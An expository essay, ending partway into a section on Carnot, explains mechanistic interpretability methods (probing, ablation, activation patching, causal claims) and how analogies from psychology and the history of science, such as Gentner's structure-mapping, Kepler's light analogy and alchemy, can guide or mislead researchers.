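# How analogies help and mislead mechanistic interpretability

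## What interpretability researchers study and how they test a claim

Mechanistic interpretability researchers try to explain what trained neural networks compute by studying their internal parts. These parts are unlabeled arrays of numbers, so researchers use analogies to think about them, such as treating a layer as a store of facts or a network as a compiled program. An analogy can suggest a good experiment or a false conclusion. For example, a researcher who thinks of a network's internal numbers as gauges on a control panel may find a gauge that reliably shows where each phrase of a sentence begins, and conclude that the network uses this information. The researcher may then erase the information and find that the network predicts words just as well as before.

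Interpretability research is needed because nobody writes a neural network's weights by hand. Developers choose an architecture and a training procedure, and training sets the weights, which can number in the billions. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, requires a mechanistic analysis to engage with the network's internals, beyond its inputs and outputs, and to make causal claims that rest on interventions. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) defines understanding as the ability to use knowledge of a network's mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve some other practical goal, such as controlling it.

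### A transformer, step by step

Most of this research concerns transformers, the architecture behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. Given some text, a transformer language model computes a probability for every possible next piece of text. For example, the likely next word after "She praised the Nobel Peace" is "Prize".

The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Here each word can count as one token, which makes five positions. For each token the model looks up a vector, a list of numbers learned in training. In small models the list has hundreds of entries, in large ones tens of thousands. (Information about word order enters too, in ways that differ between models.)

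That vector is the starting value of the residual stream at its position. The name comes from Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. The model passes the five streams through a stack of blocks, 96 of them in GPT-3, and each block contains a set of attention heads followed by a feed-forward layer. Both read from the stream and add their results back into it. Leaving out a rescaling step, the stream after $\ell$ blocks is

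$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} \left(\text{Attn}_k + \text{FF}_k\right)$$

where $h_0$ is the starting vector and the other terms are what the heads and the feed-forward layer of block $k$ added. The stream does no processing of its own, as Elhage and colleagues point out, and whatever a layer adds stays there unless a later layer actively removes it.

An attention head copies information from earlier positions to the current one. At each position it multiplies the stream by three learned matrices to get three shorter vectors, called the query, key and value. To update the position of "Peace", the head takes the dot product of that position's query with the key at every position so far, and divides by a constant. Suppose the resulting scores for the five words are 0, 0, 1, 5 and 1. A function called softmax turns them into positive weights that sum to 1, and "Nobel" gets about 0.95. The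 head then averages the five values using those weights, multiplies the result by a fourth matrix and adds it to the stream at "Peace", which now carries information about the word before it. Choosing where to copy from, which uses the queries and keys, is mathematically separable from computing what to copy, which uses the values and the fourth matrix.

The feed-forward layer works on each position separately. It computes $W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2$. The first matrix expands the stream into a larger set of numbers, called neurons. A nonlinear function $\sigma$ then sets the negative ones to zero or does something similar, and the second matrix turns the result into an update to the stream. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) describe a hypothetical neuron that responds to "Nobel" and "Peace" together. Suppose the neuron receives 1 for each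 word and has a bias of −1.5. With both words present, the total is 0.5 and the neuron is active. With only one, the total is −0.5, which $\sigma$ sets to zero. When the neuron is active, its contribution to the stream raises the score of "Prize" by 4.

After the last block, the model multiplies the stream at the final position by one more matrix to get a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. Softmax then turns the scores into probabilities. If "Prize" scores 12 and "Corps" scores 9, the difference of 3 makes "Prize" about twenty times as probable. Without the neuron, "Prize" would score 8 and "Corps" would be more probable.

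An activation is any number or vector that the network computes, such as the stream at "Peace", the head's output or the neuron's 0.5. Activations change with every input, while the weights stay fixed. A feature is a property of the input that researchers think the network represents, usually as a direction in the space of activations; "the previous word is Nobel" might be one. Definitions vary. Barez and colleagues require a feature to have a causal role in behaviour, whereas Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, call any subspace of a representation a feature and leave its meaning to be established by experiment. A circuit is a set of components and connections that researchers propose as the mechanism of one behaviour. In the example, it consists of the head that copies "Nobel" and the neuron that responds to the pair.

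### Probes, and the difference between present and used

A probe is a simple classifier, usually linear, that a researcher trains to predict a property from activations. For example, if each activation consists of three numbers, a probe for nouns might add the first number to half of the second and classify the word as a noun if the total is above zero. For the activation (2, −1, 0.5), the total is 1.5, so the probe classifies the word as a noun. If the probe classifies 900 of 1,000 new words correctly, and always giving the most common answer would get only 600 right, then the activations contain information about whether a word is a noun.

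Now suppose the next component of the network doubles the third number and does not use the other two. Its output is 1, and it stays 1 whatever the first two numbers are. The probe correctly identified information that the activation contains, but the network does not use that information.

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, found a case much like this in BERT, a language model trained to fill in hidden words. Their probe was 85% accurate at telling whether a word began a phrase, against 59% for always giving the more common answer. They then erased this information by training a linear probe, removing the directions it relied on from the activations, and repeating with a new probe until none did better than always giving the most common answer. This barely changed BERT's accuracy at predicting words, which went from 94.00% to 94.21%. Erasing coarse part-of-speech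 information (noun, verb and so on) cut accuracy from 94% to 62%. Across the six properties they tested, how well a probe could read a property had no clear relation to how much erasing it reduced BERT's accuracy.

The phrase result needs some care, because in that test BERT could see the word it had to predict, which makes the task easy. With the word hidden, as in BERT's training, erasing phrase starts lowered accuracy by 0.8 of a percentage point, against about 0.25 for erasing the same number of random directions, so BERT probably uses the information a little in that setting. Elazar and colleagues intervened only near the end of the network, and they suggest that earlier layers may already have used the information. Barez and colleagues caution that unchanged performance cannot prove that a network doesn't use some information, because a second copy or another pathway may preserve the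 behaviour.

The same gap appears in newer models and for properties that matter more. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and Sinha (2026) studied a probe that predicts whether a statement is true from the activations of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a Google language model. They broke the activations into features with a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to rewrite activations as a sum of a few entries from a large learned list. Removing features shared by the probe and the model flipped the model's output up to 27% of the time, compared with 6% for equally large sets of features that only the probe relied on and 1% for random features. Researchers could not tell the shared features from the probe-only ones by looking at the probe's weights alone.

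### Ablation

In ablation, researchers remove or overwrite a component's output to see what changes. In the Nobel example, a researcher might set the attention head's output to zero. The neuron then receives only the 1 from "Peace" and stays off. The score for "Prize" falls from 12 to 8, while the score for "Corps" stays at 9. The difference between the two scores goes from 3 to −1, and the model now predicts "Corps".

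Setting a component's output to zero can break things that have nothing to do with the behaviour under study. For example, a head might output roughly 10 on every input, and later layers might depend on that constant. Mean ablation instead replaces the output with its average over many inputs, here about 10, so it removes only what varies between inputs. Heimersheim and Nanda consider this slightly more principled, since an activation of zero has no special meaning.

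Any intervention that damages a network enough will lower its performance, so an ablation also needs a control. Erasing information from BERT is a kind of ablation, and Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated part of that work in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*. When they erased grammatical dependency labels by the original method, which removed 779 directions, word-prediction accuracy fell from 94% to 9%. Removing 779 random directions lowered it to 5%, so the drop is not strong evidence that BERT uses the labels. A more precise method removed only 41 directions and lowered accuracy to 79%, while removing 41 random directions left it at 94%. This comparison supports the claim that BERT uses the labels. They did not retest phrase starts, but the original erasure there removed only 36 directions and barely affected performance,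 so that result is hard to attribute to excessive damage.

An ablation can also make a component look less important than it is. In some networks, later components compensate for the loss of an ablated one, which is called self-repair. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which the compensation was about 70% of the original effect. With that much compensation, removing a head that normally adds 4 to the right answer's score would lower the score by only 1.2.

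### Activation patching

Activation patching replaces an activation with its value from a run on a different input and measures the change in output. The two inputs should differ in one controlled respect. "She praised the American Peace" is a suitable second input because the likely next word is now "Corps". Suppose the score of "Prize" minus the score of "Corps" is 3 on the Nobel sentence and −1 on the American one. A researcher runs the Nobel sentence and saves the attention head's output at "Peace", then runs the American sentence, overwrites the head's output with the saved one, and lets the computation continue. The neuron switches on and the difference rises to 3. Patching a different head might raise the difference only to −0.6, which recovers 0.4 of the gap of 4, or 10%.

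Ablating a component disrupts everything it does, while patching isolates the difference between two inputs. Heimersheim and Nanda use the prompt "The Colosseum is in" to show how much the results depend on the second input. Patching in activations from "The Louvre is in" finds components that deal with the landmark. Patching from an Italian version of the sentence finds components that deal with the language, and may miss those that deal with the landmark.

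The direction of the patch also matters. Copying activations from the intact run into the altered one, called denoising, tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Copying them the other way, called noising, tests whether the component is necessary to maintain it. The two tests can give different results. If the altered sentence is "She praised the American Film", which changes both key words, restoring the head's output alone does nothing because the neuron still lacks "Peace". A researcher who only used denoising would wrongly dismiss the head, but noising would reveal its role. If a backup component could do the same job as the head, noising would miss the head's role and denoising would reveal it.

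For these reasons, a single patching result is weak evidence for a circuit. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, calls for four results together: patching restores the behaviour, ablation destroys it, a simpler replacement circuit preserves it, and the effect holds on examples not used to find the circuit.

### Which claims the evidence can support

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorted causal questions into a ladder of three rungs. The first rung, association, concerns whether two things occur together. The second, intervention, concerns whether changing one changes the other. The third, counterfactuals, concerns what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. Evidence from one rung does not by itself support a claim on a higher one. Joshi and colleagues apply the ladder to interpretability using the example of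 refusal, in which a chat model declines a harmful request. Users sometimes get around refusal with specially designed prompts called jailbreaks.

| Rung | Question | Method | What a positive result supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Do activations at this layer predict whether the model refuses? | Probe | Refusal is decodable from this layer | Whether this layer computes refusal |
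| Intervention | Does replacing the activation change how often the model refuses? | Ablation, activation patching | Intervening here changes refusal under the tested conditions | Whether this is the only mechanism, and whether the effect extends to new jailbreaks |
| Counterfactual | For one prompt that jailbroke the model, which change in activation would have caused refusal? | An intervention on that prompt, plus an account of what stays fixed | This change would have caused refusal for this prompt | Whether the same holds for other prompts |

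In the notation of causal inference, a probe compares $p(y \mid h)$ with $p(y)$, where $h$ is the activation and $y$ is whether the model refuses. An intervention estimates $p(y \mid do(h := \tilde{h}))$, where $do$ means that the researcher sets $h$ to a chosen value $\tilde{h}$. A probe can predict refusal perfectly from an activation that has no effect on refusal. For example, an earlier layer might represent another concept, such as whether the topic is violent, that affects both the activation and the refusal.

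Joshi and colleagues regard most counterfactual claims, which sit on the third and top rung, as unverifiable without controlled supervision, even though a network, unlike a patient in a drug trial, can process the same input twice with one activation changed. A counterfactual claim has to specify what stays fixed when the activation changes, and one of their open questions is when patching a transformer really answers a counterfactual. Partly for this reason, they use "necessary" more strictly than Heimersheim and Nanda do. Noising shows that a component matters on average over a set of prompts, but Joshi and colleagues define necessity for a specific input, which places it on the third rung. They recommend testing in both directions as a practical step towards establishing necessity.

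Analogies supply hypotheses, which causal tests can check. They are not themselves evidence at any of these levels, because thinking of an analogy involves no measurement of the network. Sharkey and colleagues divide reverse engineering into breaking a network into parts, forming hypotheses about what the parts do, and testing those hypotheses. Researchers use analogies in the first two steps. Picturing a component as something familiar gives a researcher a guess about its function and often an idea for an experiment. If the experiment contradicts the guess, the researcher has to revise the account of what the parts do or divide the network differently.

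## How an analogy leads people to conclusions

A researcher who pictures part of a network as something familiar will assume that some facts about the familiar thing are also true of the network, and ignore the rest. Psychologists can predict fairly well which facts people carry over. Their work explains how an analogy can suggest something new about a network, and why different analogies lead to different mistakes.

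### Which facts carry over

In *Structure-Mapping* (1983), the psychologist Dedre Gentner proposed rules for how people interpret an analogy such as "The hydrogen atom is like the solar system". The solar system is the base, the familiar domain that the analogy borrows from, and the atom is the target, the domain to be understood. The listener matches the sun with the nucleus and a planet with the electron, and these matches are the mapping.

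The listener then concludes that the electron revolves around the nucleus, but doesn't conclude that the nucleus is yellow or hot. Gentner's explanation is that "yellow" and "hot" are attributes, which describe one object, while "revolves around" is a relation, which connects two. People carry over relations and discard attributes. If $b_1$ and $b_2$ are objects in the base, and $t_1$ and $t_2$ are their matches in the target, then

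$$R(b_1, b_2) \rightarrow R(t_1, t_2) \qquad \text{but} \qquad A(b_1) \nrightarrow A(t_1)$$

where $R$ is any relation and $A$ is any attribute. With the planet as $b_1$, the sun as $b_2$ and "revolves around" as $R$, the rule gives "the electron revolves around the nucleus".

People expect analogous things to share relations, but they expect things that are simply alike to share attributes as well. If an astronomer says that a star system in the Andromeda galaxy is like ours, listeners expect a medium-sized yellow star as well as orbiting planets. Gentner treats the difference as a matter of degree, since two things can share many relations and anywhere from none to all of their attributes. Some direct evidence supports the link between analogy and relations. When people explained comparisons such as "A cigarette is like a time bomb", they wrote mostly about relations, though they did not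 favour relations when they described single objects.

People don't carry over every relation, however. The sun is more massive than a planet, and it is also hotter than a planet. Both statements are relations between the same two objects, yet only the first seems to be part of the analogy. Gentner accounts for this with the principle of systematicity: people prefer relations that belong to a system tied together by causes or laws. In notation,

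$$R'\big(R_1(b_1, b_2),\, R_2(b_1, b_2)\big) \rightarrow R'\big(R_1(t_1, t_2),\, R_2(t_1, t_2)\big)$$

where $R'$ is a higher-order relation, meaning one that connects other relations. "Causes" is an example: the attraction between sun and planet causes the planet to revolve around the sun.

"More massive than" belongs to such a system. The sun and the planet pull on each other with equal force, so

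$$F = \frac{G\, m_s m_p}{r^2} = m_p a_p = m_s a_s$$

where $m_s$ and $m_p$ are the masses of the sun and the planet, $a_s$ and $a_p$ are their accelerations, $r$ is the distance between them and $G$ is a constant. It follows that $a_p / a_s = m_s / m_p$. The sun is about 333,000 times as massive as the Earth, so the Earth accelerates 333,000 times as much and does nearly all the moving. If the planet were the more massive of the two, the sun would revolve around it. Temperature appears nowhere in the equation, and a cold sun of the same mass would hold the same planets in the same orbits. That is why people leave "hotter than" behind. They don't need to know the equation to do this. Gentner assumes that a vague sense that force, mass and motion belong together is enough.

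### Candidate inferences

Suppose somebody explains how a house loses heat in winter by saying that heat is like water. The listener knows that puncturing a vessel of water causes the water to flow out. Because this relation is causal, the listener may infer that a hole in the wall lets heat escape. Psychologists call this a candidate inference, which is something true of the base (water) that the mapping suggests, but does not show, is true of the target (heat). The listener also knows that a vessel may have a lid, but that is an isolated fact rather than a causal one, so it suggests nothing interesting about heat.

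Gentner and Markman describe an experiment that tested which inferences people draw from an analogy. Participants read pairs of analogous stories. The base story contained two key facts, each with its own cause. The target story mentioned neither fact and contained a match for only one of the causes. When asked to predict something new about the target story, participants chose the fact with the matching cause more than twice as often as the other fact.

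Systematicity makes an inference attractive, but it doesn't make it true. Gentner and Markman call candidate inferences "only guesses", and point out that any process that can produce new truths can also produce new falsehoods. *Analogy* (Gentner, 2025), an encyclopedia entry, gives criteria for judging them. An inference must be structurally consistent, meaning that each object has only one match and matched objects play the same roles in matched relations. It must not contradict what people already know about the target. If someone has a goal, such as solving a problem, the inference should also be relevant to that goal.

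The atom shows how the second criterion works. In the solar system, mass both produces the force and determines how much each object accelerates. In the atom, charge produces the force and mass determines the acceleration. Someone who overlooks this difference might infer that the nucleus has far more charge than the electron, just as the sun has far more mass than a planet. That is false in hydrogen, where the two charges are equal in size. Even the central inference, that electrons orbit like planets, conflicted with what physicists knew, because under the classical laws of electromagnetism an orbiting electron would radiate away its energy and fall into the nucleus.

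These criteria help to select inferences worth testing, but an inference can meet all of them and still be false. The control-panel analogy suggests that a network uses whatever information a probe can find. This inference was structurally consistent, relevant to researchers' goals and compatible with what they knew about BERT before the experiment on phrase starts, which gave evidence against it.

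### Testing whether people reason with analogies

People might use analogies to talk about a subject without using them to reason about it. Someone who says that electricity "flows" may be reasoning from a picture of water, or may have reached a conclusion in some other way and borrowed a convenient word. *Flowing Waters or Teeming Crowds* (Gentner and Gentner, 1983) calls the first possibility the Generative Analogy hypothesis and the second the Surface Terminology hypothesis. Kepler and other scientists credited analogies with their discoveries, but their reports can't establish which hypothesis is right, because people are often wrong about how they reached a conclusion.

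If people reason from analogies, then people who picture electricity differently should make different mistakes, and a psychologist should be able to predict them. Gentner and Gentner compared two common analogies. In one, electricity is water moving through pipes, and a resistor is a narrow section of pipe. In the other, electricity is a crowd moving through corridors, and a resistor is a gate. Voltage corresponds to the pressure of the water or the pushing of the crowd, and current to the amount of water or number of people passing a point each second.

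The current in a simple circuit equals the voltage divided by the resistance, so a 6-volt battery and a 3-ohm resistor produce 2 amps. The experimenters asked what would happen with a second identical battery or resistor, connected either in series (one after the other) or in parallel (side by side). With these example values, the answers are:

| Added to the circuit | Current | Picture that gives the right answer |
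|---|---|---|
| Battery in series | 4 amps | One reservoir on top of another: twice the height, so twice the pressure |
| Battery in parallel | 2 amps | Two reservoirs at the same level: same height, so same pressure |
| Resistor in series | 1 amp | Two gates in a row: everyone has to get through both |
| Resistor in parallel | 4 amps | Two gates side by side: twice as many people get through |

Beginners often assume that adding batteries increases the current and adding resistors reduces it. This rule gives the right answer when the batteries or resistors are in series, but the wrong one when they are in parallel. The parallel circuits are therefore the informative ones, because people need a better rule to get them right. Similarly, if two analogies lead to the same prediction about a neural network, an experiment that confirms it gives no reason to prefer either analogy.

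People who picture water should do well on batteries, because the height of the water in a reservoir shows why the two arrangements differ. They should do worse on resistors, because they tend to see a narrow pipe as an obstacle, and two obstacles seem worse than one however they are arranged. This is a mistake about pipes, since water at the same pressure flows faster through two narrow pipes side by side than through one. People who picture crowds should do well on resistors, because it is easy to see that a second gate lets more people through. They should do worse on batteries, because nothing in a crowd behaves much like a battery.

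One interviewee, thinking of electric current as flowing water, decided that the two branches of a parallel circuit function as "one big pipe of some obscure description" and wrongly predicted less current. When the interviewer suggested imagining a crowd instead, the interviewee pictured two gates in an arena, reasoned that twice as many people could get through, and reached the right answer.

In Experiment 1, Gentner and Gentner gave the four problems to 36 high school and college students who knew little physics. For each circuit, the students marked whether the current and voltage would be higher than, lower than or the same as in the simple circuit. Afterwards they reported whether they had been thinking of flowing fluid, moving objects or something else. The analysis included only students who reported the same picture throughout and excluded water users who misunderstood reservoirs,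 which left 7 water users and 8 crowd users.

As predicted, the water users did better on batteries than on resistors, and the crowd users did the reverse. Gentner and Gentner report that the gap between battery and resistor scores differed significantly between the groups at the 5% level, but the interaction statistic, $F(1,13) = 4.53$, is just below the cut-off of about 4.67. The students also chose their own analogies and reported them only after solving the problems, so some may have picked the description that best fitted their answers.

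**Experiment 2.** To avoid the problem of self-chosen analogies, the researchers taught each student one analogy. Eighteen students with little or no knowledge of electronics read a short introduction to the formula for current and one of three explanations. Seven read about a crowd of mice on a race course, where a loudspeaker shouting encouragement represented the battery. Six read about water driven by a pump, and five about water from a reservoir.

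The crowd group did better on parallel resistors. In 93% of their answers, they judged that the current would be at least as high as with one resistor, compared with 63% for the two water groups together. This measure is lenient because it counts "equal" as correct when the right answer is "greater". Judging by the percentages, each student probably gave two answers, so 93% would be 13 answers out of 14. If so, changing one of those 13 answers would have made the difference statistically insignificant. In another task the students marked the current on a scale, and only "greater" counted as correct. The crowd group scored 71%, the pump group 50% and the reservoir group 40%. These differences were in the predicted direction but not significant.

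### When people misunderstand the base

Gentner and Gentner also predicted that the reservoir group would do best on parallel batteries, but this prediction failed. The right answer is that the voltage stays the same. The reservoir group gave it 40% of the time, the crowd group 64% and the pump group 33%, and none of these differences was significant. In the scale task, the reservoir group scored 20%, while the crowd group, whose analogy was expected to work badly for batteries, scored 86%.

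The researchers had also asked each group about its own base, and the answers suggested an explanation. The reservoir group got only 35% of the questions about water flow from two reservoirs right, about the same as guessing among "greater", "equal" and "less". Two reservoirs at the same level produce the same pressure as one, and a student who doesn't know this can't use reservoirs to work out that two parallel batteries produce the same voltage as one. In Experiment 1, the researchers had excluded water users who didn't know this, which may be why the predicted pattern appeared there.

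When water flows steadily through a pipe, the same amount passes every point each second. Later interviews found that many people, even college-educated ones, believe instead that the flow is strong near the source, weakens along the pipe and drops sharply at a narrow section. People made a very similar mistake about electricity, thinking that current dwindles as it goes around the circuit, with the biggest loss at the resistor.

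People who reason by analogy carry over their mistakes about the base along with their knowledge of it. These mistakes are easy to overlook because people usually check whether the target resembles the base and take their understanding of the base for granted. A researcher who compares a network to a brain or a compiled program can be wrong about brains or compilers as well as about the network.

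But this does not fully explain the failed prediction. The crowd group understood its own base no better, scoring 32% on the corresponding questions, yet it did best on parallel batteries in the scale task. Gentner and Gentner also came up with the explanation after seeing the results. Their second explanation is that a one-page description may not have been enough to get every student to use the new analogy. A better test would measure what each person believes about the base, use those beliefs to predict that person's errors about the target, and check those predictions.

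The two analyses included only 15 and 18 people, so neither experiment can show how strong the effect of an analogy is. Still, the results make the Surface Terminology hypothesis less likely. If analogies only supplied words, people who think of crowds would have no reason to do better on parallel resistors, but they did better both when they chose the analogy and when they were taught it.

### Which analogies come to mind

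Outside such experiments, people usually have to think of an analogy themselves, and they often fail to think of a useful one. In one well-known problem, a doctor must destroy a tumour with rays, but a beam strong enough to kill the tumour would also kill the healthy tissue in its path. The solution is to aim several weak beams at the tumour from different directions, and about 10% of people find it unaided. *The Roles of Similarity in Transfer* (Gentner, Rattermann and Forbus, 1993) reports that when Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak first gave people a story about soldiers who converge on a fort, about 30% solved the problem. About 75% solved it when the experimenters hinted that the story might be relevant, which suggests that many people could use the analogy but didn't think of it without the hint.

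Gentner and colleagues studied what brings an earlier case to mind. People read a large set of stories, and later read new ones and wrote down any old story they were reminded of. In one new story, a hawk gives some of its feathers to a hunter, who in return promises never to shoot at hawks again. Some old stories had similar characters but a different outcome, such as an eagle that gives feathers to a hunter and is shot anyway. Others had the same plot with different characters, such as a country that makes peace with an attacker by selling it computers. *Structural vs. Superficial Similarity During Unprompted Analogical Retrieval* (Minervino and Trench, 2022) reports that people recalled the stories with similar characters nearly 50% of the time and those with only the same plot less than 20% of the time. But when people rated how well inferences from one story would hold for another, they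 gave higher ratings to stories that shared a plot. How easily a comparison comes to mind is therefore a poor guide to its quality, even by the person's own standards.

Critics objected that people have little reason to think hard about stories in a laboratory, and would do better with memories that matter to them. *The Role of Surface Similarity in Analogical Retrieval* (Trench and Minervino, 2014) tested this with popular films that participants had already seen. Participants had to produce a persuasive analogy for a situation that had the same structure as a film. According to Gentner, 70% used the film when the situation also resembled it on the surface, compared with only 30% when it didn't.

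This result shows that surface similarity helps people recall memories, but not that it outweighs structural similarity when the two point to different memories. Psychologists still disagree about whether it does. *Challenging the superficial similarities superiority account for analogical retrieval* (Raynal, Clément and Sander, 2017) used stories about everyday social situations, such as ending a rivalry by helping the rival. The stories with similar settings had nothing else in common. About 85% of the memories people reported matched in structure, and 15% matched on the surface.

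Minervino and Trench replied that participants who have read only a few stories can check them one by one, which nobody can do with a lifetime of memories. They wrote a story about geologists who recreate the quakes of one of Saturn's moons in a desert and lose control of them during a safety inspection. The story has the plot of *Jurassic Park*, but its earthquakes and its firefighter in a helicopter also appear in the film *San Andreas*. Of 50 people who knew both films, 52% thought of *San Andreas* while reading and 14% of *Jurassic Park*.

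In *Bridging the “retrieval gap”*, Raynal, Clément and colleagues (2026) offer a possible way to reconcile these findings. They asked students which personal memories came to mind as they read short anecdotes, such as one about pretending to like a pen received as a gift. Per anecdote, students recalled 0.46 memories that shared only its structure, such as pretending to like some other present, and 0.04 that shared only its setting. The researchers propose that people retrieve by structure when they have a familiar category for it, such as "making up an excuse", and by surface similarity when they don't. Most people have no category for the plot of *Jurassic Park*. The comparison may have favoured structure somewhat, because some of the settings, such as knitting or carrying seaweed on boat trips, were probably rare in the students' memories. When the anecdotes had more typical settings,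 most of the memories matched both structure and setting.

The proposal also fits what psychologists know about expertise. People who know a field well are better at recalling cases that are similar only in structure, and Gentner suggests this is because they have learned the field's categories and technical terms. An electrical engineer, for example, may recognise a feedback loop in a population of animals. Interpretability researchers have this kind of expertise, but they often study components whose function nobody has worked out and for which no category exists yet. A component's name or its appearance in a diagram may then strongly influence what they compare it to. Expertise probably helps more with rejecting a bad comparison than with avoiding it. In a 1988 experiment by Laura Novick, which Gentner and colleagues describe, expert mathematicians often began by recalling problems that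 were similar only on the surface, as novices did, but discarded them more quickly.

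## Analogies in the history of science

The students who reasoned about batteries and resistors were solving problems with known answers, but scientists have often worked with an analogy for decades before anyone knew which parts of it were true.

In *Models and Analogies in Science* (1966), the British philosopher Mary Hesse sorted the parts of an analogy by what people know about them at the time. The positive analogy covers the respects in which they know that base and target agree. The negative analogy covers the known differences, and the neutral analogy covers whatever nobody has compared yet. One of her examples is sound and light, which a physicist around 1800 might have compared like this:

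| Respect | Sound | Light | Part of the analogy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounces off surfaces | Echoes | Reflections | Positive |
| Varies in strength | Loudness | Brightness | Positive |
| Crosses a vacuum | No: a bell in an airless jar falls silent | Yes: the bell stays visible | Negative |
| Two sources can cancel each other out | Yes | Unknown | Neutral |
| Needs a medium to carry it | Yes | Unknown | Neutral |

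In the early 1800s the physicist Thomas Young argued that light can cancel out as sound does, and showed that light passing through two narrow openings produces dark bands. Other physicists inferred that light, like sound, needs a medium, which they called the ether and assumed filled all of space, including spaces without air. Physicists gave up the ether only after Einstein published the theory of relativity in 1905. Discoveries and errors both come from the neutral analogy, the possible similarities that people have not yet confirmed or ruled out, because the positive and negative analogies contain only the similarities and differences people already believe exist.

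Hesse proposed that a neutral item should have a causal connection with the known similarities, and that no known difference should be essential. Bartha (2015), in *Analogy in the natural sciences*, illustrates these conditions with Hesse's comparison of the Earth and the moon. Both are spherical, but only the Earth has an atmosphere, and the question is whether the moon has people. The inference fails because people need air and don't need a round planet. But John Norton's *The Material Theory of Induction* points out that a causal condition like this would not have shown that the ether was a mistake. Sound waves have a causal connection with the air that carries them, and the comparison with light looked strong until physicists learned more about light.

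### Kepler and the light of the sun

Johannes Kepler published his first book in 1596. He accepted Copernicus's view that the planets go round the sun, and he had noticed that the outer planets move more slowly than the inner ones. Saturn, for example, is about 9.5 times as far from the sun as the Earth is but takes 29 years to complete an orbit, so it moves at about a third of the Earth's speed. Kepler saw two possible explanations. Each planet might have its own moving soul, with weaker souls farther out, or a single soul in the sun might move all the planets and have less effect on the distant ones.

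Kepler thought that a single soul in the sun moved the planets, and he used light to work out how its power might weaken with distance. *Analogical Reasoning and Conceptual Change* (Gentner, Brem and colleagues, 1997) traces this analogy through his books. The sun's motive power corresponds to its light, a planet to an object that the light falls on, and the planet's speed to the object's brightness. Light gets dimmer with distance because the same amount spreads over a larger area, and Kepler inferred that the motive power also spreads out without being lost. The analogy also helped him address the objection that nobody could detect anything between the sun and a planet that might push the planet. Light, as Kepler understood it, also crosses space undetected and has a visible effect only where it lands.

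Kepler then looked for places where the comparison failed. An opaque body blocks light, but planets don't stop moving during an eclipse, so he concluded that the motive power could not be light itself. The rate at which the power weakens with distance was a harder problem. Light from the sun spreads over a sphere of area $4\pi r^2$, so at twice the distance it is a quarter as strong, but Kepler's theory required the motive power to be half as strong. He argued at length that this power spreads only in a plane, around a circle of circumference $2\pi r$, which would make it half as strong at twice the distance.

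Kepler used that argument to defend a mistaken idea. He believed that a planet would stop if nothing pushed it, so he thought the sun pushed the planets along their orbits. In Newton's physics, a planet keeps moving by inertia while the sun's gravity pulls it inward. Gravity weakens with the square of the distance, as light does, and Kepler had explained away this feature of light.

Kepler's lasting idea was that a physical force from the sun governs the planets' motion. In notes from 1621, he told readers to replace "soul" with "force", and explained that the comparison with light had changed his mind. This is better evidence than most scientists leave, and he also described his dead ends in unusual detail. But Gentner and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can be certain from written records how he reached his conclusions, and they cite a historian who thinks Kepler arranged one of his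 books to persuade other astronomers.

Kepler got the shape of the orbits from Tycho Brahe's observations, not from the analogy. He tried to fit a circular orbit to Mars, but it disagreed with the observations by 8 minutes of arc, about a quarter of the width of the full moon. That small error made him give up circles, and he eventually settled on ellipses.

### The alchemists and the rules that replaced their practice

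Kepler loved analogies but disliked the way alchemists used them. Alchemists hoped to turn cheap metals into gold, and they believed that resemblances reveal hidden connections between things. Gentner and Jeziorski (1993), in *The shift from metaphor to analogy in Western science*, list six rules that they think modern scientists follow without stating them. Alchemical writings break all six:

| Rule | What it requires | How alchemists broke it |
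|---|---|---|
| Structural consistency | Each object has one match | In one comparison of an egg with a person, the white and the yolk both stood for flesh |
| Relational focus | Relations matter, and the objects' own qualities don't | They matched gold with the sun because both are yellow |
| Systematicity | Connected systems of relations count for more than isolated ones | They matched the moon with white by its colour, but Jupiter with blue because the god Jupiter ruled the sky |
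| No extraneous associations | Other links between base and target add nothing | They thought lead suited Saturn better because one is heavy and the other slow |
| No mixed analogies | The relations come from a single base | They described the philosopher's stone as an egg, a seed and a person all at once |
| Analogy is not causation | A likeness between two things does not imply that one causes the other | They held that each planet generated its matching metal in the earth |

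The rule about causation concerns causal links between the two events being compared, and causal links within each event can still strengthen the analogy. Suppose Ida pushes Sam, who hits a tree, and a dolphin pushes a whale, which hits a buoy. The analogy is stronger if each push caused the collision that followed. It is no stronger if Ida's push also caused the dolphin's push, and the similarity between the two events is no reason to think that it did.

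Alchemists drew causal conclusions even from written symbols. As late as 1727, the chemist Herman Boerhaave argued that iron is essentially gold mixed with something corrosive, because iron's symbol contains the circle that stands for gold. Kepler had insisted that analogies should compare real things and that other evidence should confirm them. After using an analogy in his work on curves, he wrote, "Analogy has shown, and Geometry confirms."

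Gentner and Jeziorski date the change in practice to roughly 1570–1640, when several writers argued openly about the proper use of resemblance. They conclude that other factors, such as the alchemists' secrecy, spiritual aims and limited knowledge of chemistry, explain only part of the difference. But their case rests on a few famous figures, so it is weak evidence of how ordinary investigators reasoned in either period.

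One of the examples that Gentner and Jeziorski use to illustrate good practice follows all six rules, yet part of it was false.

### Carnot and the fall of heat

In 1824 the French engineer Sadi Carnot published a book about how much work a heat engine, such as a steam engine, can do. Most scientists then believed that heat was caloric, a weightless fluid that nobody could create or destroy. Carnot compared an engine with a waterfall. The power of a waterfall depends on the amount of water and the height of the fall, and he reasoned that the power of an engine similarly depends on the amount of caloric and the difference in temperature between the engine's hot and cold parts.

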